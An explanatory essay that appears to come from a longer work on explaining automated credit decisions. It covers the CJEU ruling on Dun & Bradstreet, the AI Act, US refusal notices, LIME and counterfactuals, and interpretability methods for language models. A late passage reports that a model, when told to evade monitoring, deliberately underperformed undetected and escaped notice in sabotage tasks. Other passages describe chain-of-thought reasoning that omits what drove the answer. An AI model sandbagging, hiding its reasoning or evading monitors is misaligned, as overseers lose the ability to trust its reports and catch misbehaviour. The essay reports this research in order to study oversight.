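A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

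The Court held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must make clear to her which of her data the company used, so that she can contest the decision. The company must provide this even when the calculation is complicated, but it can't just send her a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

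An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK, among other things, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require this and suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

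### Would the applicant learn what would have changed the result?

The bank can easily provide such a statement from the point score. The applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment, which would have made her risk 4.7%, or with an income above $80,000, which would have made it 11.9%.

But an inherently interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy the judgment. A bank that sent an applicant the 20 curves of an additive model might be giving her the kind of formula the Court considered insufficient. The bank would still have to identify what mattered in her case and explain it in words.

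LIME correctly identifies the missed payments as the main reason, but its numbers are a poor guide to what would have happened with different data. Its linear model predicts a risk of 33.6% for her instead of 26.9%. The table shows the linear model's predictions for the two changes.

| Change | LIME's linear model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 2.6%, accepted | 4.7%, accepted |
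| Income above $80,000 | 24.6%, refused | 11.9%, accepted |

If the bank relied on LIME's linear model, it would wrongly tell her that a higher income could not have changed the decision. If she saw only the list of weights, she might subtract 0.09 from her actual risk and get 17.9%. That figure is wrong, but it is below the limit, so she would correctly conclude that a higher income could have changed the decision.

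LIME also lists only *K* features. If a model uses 30 pieces of personal data and LIME lists five, the bank has to tell the applicant separately about the other 25.

The anchor gives the true reason for this refusal, but it doesn't show what would have happened if she had missed fewer payments. Suppose another applicant has two missed payments, high debts and a short credit history, for a total of four points. The same anchor applies to him, but if he had missed only one payment, he would still have had two points and the bank would still have refused him.

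A bank could fix both problems by running its model on altered versions of the application and reporting the outputs. It could use LIME or Anchors to decide which changes to try, but the applicant's answer would come from the outputs.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that a country can't decide every such case in advance.

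A company may therefore still be able to keep its formula from applicants. This makes LIME and Anchors attractive to companies with secret models, since both can produce an explanation without revealing the formula. But a company that uses them this way should expect data protection authorities to ask for more, because the GDPR lets them demand any information they need for their work. They could then compare the explanation with the model.

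### Does Article 86 of the AI Act already apply?

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In CK's case, it applied to the company that calculated the score, even though a different company refused the contract. It might not apply if a loan officer considered the score along with other evidence and made her own decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes much of this gap. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. These systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, include those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the request must go to the organisation using the system, not the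 company that built it.

LIME or an anchor could help a bank describe the main elements of the decision, in this case the missed payments. Neither covers the system's role in the decision, because both methods apply only to the model. The bank would have to add that it refuses anyone who scores above 20%, and say whether a loan officer can overrule the score.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

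On the wording of the Act, Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus moved the dates of the other high-risk duties but didn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also notes that duties the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their dates.

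However, a bank could give two reasons why nobody can use it yet:

- The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they are among the rules postponed to December 2027. The bank could argue that until then its model isn't legally high-risk.
- Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model in use today.

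The second argument is harder to answer because Article 111 refers to the whole Act, and a court may have to decide the question. An applicant could reply that the Omnibus describes this grace period as sparing existing designs from new requirements and certification, which has little to do with her right to an explanation.

The delay also affects banks that buy their models. They need information from the seller to explain a model's decisions, but the seller's duty to provide instructions is in Section 2, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. For now, an applicant in the EU has a stronger legal claim under the GDPR.

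### What a refusal notice must contain in the United States

US law is narrower but more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to be factors that the lender considered, and suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It accepts several ways of selecting them, such as picking the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average applicant.

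This is easy to calculate for the point score. A fifth of applicants get two points for missed payments, so the average is 0.4 points and she is 1.6 points worse. A tenth get −1 for a high income, so the average is −0.1 and she is 0.1 points worse. She did better than average on debts and credit history. The notice could therefore contain a single reason, "two or more missed payments in the last two years".

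LIME does better under US law than under the GDPR. US law requires the principal reasons, not predictions about different data, and it allows comparisons with averages, which LIME's weights resemble. Among the features that raised her risk, LIME ranks the missed payments first and income second, as the official method does. The anchor also contains the right reason. But if a bank refused almost everyone, the anchor could be empty, and the bank would have no reason to write in the notice.

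With a real black box, nobody knows the correct ranking of features, so LIME's ranking can't be checked against it. If LIME gave a high rank to a feature that played no part in the prediction, as it often did in Amoukou and Brunel's simulations, the notice would give the applicant a false reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender had to give specific and accurate reasons however complicated its algorithm was. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused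 someone.

In May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance doesn't change the Act or Regulation B. A National Consumer Law Center article, NCLC (2025), explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

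For the applicant's refusal, the results under the three laws are as follows:

| What the bank needs | LIME | Anchor | Point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of different data (one way to satisfy the GDPR) | Unreliable | Not included | Exact |
| Role of the system (Article 86) | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Principal reason (US law) | Correct here, but hard to check for a black box | Correct here, but hard to check for a black box | Correct, and anyone can check it |

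### When the bank benefits from a bad explanation

So far, the bank has tried to explain its decision honestly. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the law can't rely on this. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, in which interests conflict. A developer looking for faults in her own model is in a cooperative situation, and so is a company working with doctors on software for detecting skin cancer. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The bank would therefore prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so.

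People also have less reason to be truthful in a single exchange than in a long relationship. A doctor who keeps getting bad explanations will stop using the software, but a rejected applicant gets one letter and can't compare it with anything.

The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction by an income model with 12 features. SHAP found that the first feature contributed strongly, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. A bank can also choose the method's settings, the exact shape of the model and sometimes the data with which it compares the applicant, all of which can affect the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated black box there is no single true reason to test these choices against.

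Here is an invented example of how the choice could matter. An applicant has a low income and lives in district A, where 80% of the bank's applicants live. Only 10% of applicants have a low income. The model gives these risks:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40% | 13% |
| Higher income | 15% | 10% |

If the bank changes one feature at a time, moving her to district B lowers her risk by 27 percentage points and raising her income lowers it by 25, so her address is the main reason. Suppose the bank instead runs LIME with equal proximity weights, and the copies have low incomes and addresses in district A as often as real applicants do. Her income then gets a weight of 0.21 and her address only 0.07, so an explanation with *K* = 1 mentions only income.

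Both calculations are correct, but the bank has good reason to prefer the second. If many people in district A belong to the same ethnic group, an explanation that names the address could lead to a discrimination case, while "low income" sounds like an ordinary reason to refuse a loan.

A dishonest company could go further, since researchers have shown that it is possible to get harmless-looking explanations from a biased model.

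### Could rules or audits solve this?

One reply is that regulators could require all lenders to use the same method, kernel width, number of features and comparison data. The commentary on Regulation B already does something similar by describing acceptable ways to select reasons, although lenders can still choose among them.

Fixed settings would stop the bank from switching between the two calculations above. But if the regulator chose the second, every bank using it would have an official reason to leave out the address. And if several models were equally accurate, a bank could still pick the one whose official explanations look best.

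Bordt and colleagues argue that having an auditor check the explanations would at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In most cases, an auditor who can run the model would do better to test its decisions directly. In the example, she could do this without LIME by changing the address on every refused application and counting how many the model would then accept.

This is a good argument about auditors, but it doesn't help an applicant, who can't run the model and needs a reason before she can decide whether to complain. Audits could still protect her if they covered the letters that banks send. An auditor could sample the letters and rerun the model to check whether the changes described in them would have led to a different decision. The Court's ruling on trade secrets makes such checks easier, because a company can't refuse to show an authority the relevant information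 just by calling it secret.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a black box has considerable discretion, which neither explanations nor regulation can fully remove. If society won't accept this discretion for some decisions, the only solution they see is to forbid black boxes there and favour inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Rudin proposes a similar ban, but she worries mainly that explanations are inaccurate, whereas Bordt and colleagues worry that the bank can choose among them.

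### Counterfactuals as a legal remedy

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to serve the aims of the GDPR without revealing how the model works internally. The applicant would learn what change would have got her the loan, and the bank could keep its formula secret. Their proposal also fits the Court's later suggestion that a company could describe how different data would have affected the result.

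Rudin objects that a refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and the right one to give depends on which change is easiest for the applicant. One person could pay off a debt more easily than find a better job, while another might find the job more easily. The bank doesn't know which change is easiest, and the answer may change over time. The applicant refused under the point score earns $38,000, so telling her that she needed more than $80,000 would be of little use.

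When a bank's interests conflict with an applicant's, the bank can also hide something by choosing which counterfactual to give. It could truthfully tell the applicant from district A that she would have got the loan with a higher income, since her risk would have been 15%. It could leave out that she would also have got it with an address in district B, and an auditor who checked the letter would find nothing false in it.

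US law offers some protection against this because a true counterfactual isn't necessarily the principal reason. A notice mentioning only income would not be enough for the applicant with two missed payments.

A regulator could require banks to list every change to a single feature that would have reversed the decision. That would work for the four lines of the point score, but reversing many refusals takes a combination of changes, and a model with 30 yes-or-no features has 435 possible pairs. With the point score, the applicant could work out the combinations herself and choose the one that suited her.

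## Does the argument reach large language models?

The black boxes discussed so far output a category, a probability or a price. A large language model outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most capable models are black boxes in both of Rudin's senses, because they have billions of parameters and their owners keep them secret.

Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file, and the model replies, "Refuse the loan, because she missed two payments." Unlike the output of the 400 trees, this reply includes a reason. The bank could accept that reason or use a method like LIME to look for another. If it had access to the network, it could also examine how the network produced the reply.

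### What to remove and what to measure

LIME removes parts of an input and fits a linear model to the resulting numbers. For a language model, both the parts and the numbers are harder to choose.

Removing single tokens can leave broken text unlike what the model normally reads, so the output may change because the text is broken. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore adapts LIME to remove whole sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead chooses which words to replace and has a language model fill the gaps, so that every altered copy is fluent. It reports explanations that are more stable and plausible than those from random deletion. But a plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and fluent replacements can make an ignored word seem to matter, as with "Oscar" in Anchors.

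If a model answers from several documents, each document can be a feature. The simplest method leaves out one document at a time, which can fail when two contain the same information. Suppose the applicant's credit report and her letter both mention the missed payments. The model gives "Refuse" a probability of 0.9 with at least one of these documents and 0.2 with neither. Removing only one changes nothing, so this method gives both a score of zero. LIME also tries removing both, and with equal proximity weights it gives each a score of 0.35.

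The next step is to choose what number to fit. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) describes an earlier method, gSMILE, that generates a new reply to each altered prompt and measures its distance from the original reply. This takes a lot of computation. With LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies and replies of 200 tokens, explaining one reply would require generating a million tokens.

Calculating how probable the original reply is after each altered prompt takes less computation than generating new replies, because a model can score an existing text in one pass. Outsiders often can't get these probabilities from a closed model, so RoPE-LIME calculates them with an open-source model instead. The resulting weights describe how the open model responds to the prompt. If the closed model relied on the applicant's postcode and the open model on her missed payments, both might give "Refuse" a high probability,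 but the explanation would name the missed payments instead of the postcode.

SHAP has similar difficulties. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that exact SHAP values require running the model on every subset of the input tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, while a prompt split into ten sentences has 1,024. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says that SHAP has no well-founded theory for open-ended text. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), methods of this kind mainly suit simpler tasks such as sentiment classification. They therefore apply best to a language model used as a classifier, for example one made to answer only "accept" or "refuse".

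### Three explanations of one small network

Even for a classifier, different explanation methods can measure different things. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for several explanations of a small review classifier with a single layer of attention, the component large language models are built on.

In its simplest version, the network gives each word *t* a share of attention α*ₜ* and a number *u*ₜ, which one can think of as the word's vote. The output is the weighted sum of the votes:

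*f* = Σ α*ₜ* · *u*ₜ

A review is positive if *f* is above zero. Three methods explain this output as follows:

- Attention weights report α*ₜ* alone.
- LIME's weight is roughly proportional to α*ₜu*ₜ minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces the word.
- "Gradient times input" measures how *f* responds if the word's internal representation becomes slightly stronger. From the formula for the gradient, this is α*ₜu*ₜ + α*ₜs*ₜ(*u*ₜ − *f*), where *s*ₜ is the raw score that determines the word's share of attention.

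The table gives invented numbers for three words in a long review with *f* = −0.5, assuming that the placeholder's vote is zero.

| Word | Raw score | Attention | Vote | LIME (before scaling) | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "popular" | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |
| "questionable" | 0 | 0.02 | −3 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| "superb" | −0.69 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.009 |

Attention ranks "popular" first, although the word's vote is zero. LIME gives it no weight, because replacing it with the placeholder would change nothing. Gradient times input gives it a small positive value, because more attention to "popular" would leave less for the negative words.

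In a real example from the paper, attention also ranked "popular" first, but the other methods gave different rankings. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post hoc methods reveal more than attention weights alone, which leave out everything the network does afterwards. Their formula for LIME is an approximation for long texts, and their analysis covers one layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

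### Can a model's own reasons be trusted?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can read like a convincing account of how the model reached its answer even when it doesn't match the model's computation.

Researchers test this with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
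2. Choose one of the other options at random and add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The hint probably caused the switch in most of the remaining cases, though some switches happen by chance. If a model changes 6% of its answers when asked again without a hint, and each question has three other options, about 2% of its answers would switch to the hinted option by chance.

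The usual test counts reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which tested models with three to eight billion parameters, argues that such reasoning can be incomplete but still faithful. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider option B more carefully, and the arguments it then writes down might determine its answer.

The difference matters less to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note saying the branch manager would refuse her. The language model refuses her and gives only her missed payments as the reason, but it would have accepted her without the note. Even if the missed payments played a part, she needs to know about the note. The bank could detect the note's effect by deleting the note and running the model again, so a perturbation method can catch an omission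 in the model's own explanation.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably didn't depend on that step. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but that study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

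Faithfulness is also different from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

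OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Still, Astra's greater capability did not make its reasoning better evidence about its behaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

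### Does looking inside the network help?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the field's central idea is the circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling parts of the network. The behaviour should persist when they disable everything outside the circuit, and deteriorate when they disable the circuit itself.

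Circuits partly answer Rudin's objection that an explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons, because a circuit has to consist of parts that the network has. In the bank example, the surrogate used years in the job, but nobody could have found a part of the bank's secret model that did.

Circuits are still simplified accounts that researchers make after training, and they can be too general or too particular to explain a decision. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, were similar both across examples of the same task and across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. If the same layers appear in the circuits for refusing a loan and for translating a letter, naming them explains little about the refusal.

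Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different features. LIME's explanations similarly change between runs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network has only one correct mechanistic explanation. They trained a network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

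It is easy to see how one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is half the sum of the two inputs.

| Inputs | Activity | Read as "at least one" (cutoff 0.25) | Read as "both" (cutoff 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings fit the neuron perfectly, but they describe different steps in an algorithm. With several neurons, the number of combinations grows quickly.

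Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting with a possible algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but generally left more than one explanation.

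These are toy networks, and nobody can check every circuit in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That might satisfy a developer. It is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her, because the bank could choose among several valid circuits, as it can among several valid LIME settings. Mechanistic interpretability avoids some of Rudin's objections because people can test its claims inside the network, but it doesn't give the complete account that a short rule list does.

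### Language models designed to be readable

Removing most of a language model's connections can make its calculation easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

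One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and the researchers could follow the whole calculation. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence of understanding a model than a plausible explanation is.

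*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

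A concept bottleneck is less strict. It leaves most of the network as it is but makes the last step pass through concepts that people can name. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used this design for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to particular techniques. For each token *y* that the model might write, its score is

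score(*y*) = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model learns the unlabelled concepts itself, and the remainder covers whatever the concepts miss. The sum is exact, so people can see how much each concept added to a token's score. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts account for 0.876 of the score on average, ignoring signs. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts. If the labelled concepts contributed 2 points, the unlabelled ones 5 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 7/8, or 0.875, even though the labelled concepts contributed only a quarter of the score.

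A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. As with prototype networks for images, people can read the final sum without knowing how the network calculated the numbers in it. The concept module contains only about 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling's developers don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

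According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In their experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Removing the remainder would have made every prediction depend entirely on concepts, but the developers kept it because the model performed much worse without it in tests.

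The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) concludes that interpretable language models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. As of October 2026, no inherently interpretable language model is as capable as the best black boxes.

### What would Rudin's ban cover?

Rudin's ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it would not stop people from using black-box language models for work that only those models can do well. Her reporting rule could still apply, in which case a company would have to state how much worse an interpretable model such as Steerling performed on the same task.

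The relevant comparison is between models for a particular decision. If a bank asks a language model to assess applicants from their income, debts and missed payments, the alternative is a point score or an additive model, and such models are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. The ban could therefore apply to this use of a language model even though no interpretable model matches its general abilities.

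The harder cases are decisions that depend on text or images, such as a diagnosis based on a doctor's notes. A point score can't take the notes as input, and turning them into a table by hand takes time and may leave out something important.

### Using a language model without letting it decide

A middle course is to have the language model read the text and a small transparent model make the decision. For example, the language model could extract the number of missed payments, total debts, income and length of credit history from an applicant's documents. The bank would then use its point score to calculate her risk from these four entries.

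The bank could show her the entries and the passages they came from. If the language model had counted an on-time payment as missed, she could point this out. She wouldn't need to know how the language model produced the entries, because she could check them against the documents.

This works only if people can check the entries. If the language model also filled in "seems reliable: yes or no", and the score counted that answer, part of the decision would again come from a black box. The applicant could see that she had lost points for seeming unreliable, but not why the model had judged her that way.

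*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar division to images. An existing model describes each image in several captions, and a separate classifier makes a prediction from them. Concept bottlenecks have a known problem with training pushing hidden information into the concepts, but the classifier's training can't do this to the captions because the captioning model gets no further training. People can read the captions, but the whole decision is transparent only if they can also follow the classifier.

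A bank could also limit the language model to the design stage. The model might read old loan files and suggest features for a point score, such as recent changes of address. The bank's analysts would reject unsuitable suggestions, fit the score to past loans and test it on new ones. The finished score would not use a language model, so an applicant could check her result by adding up her points.
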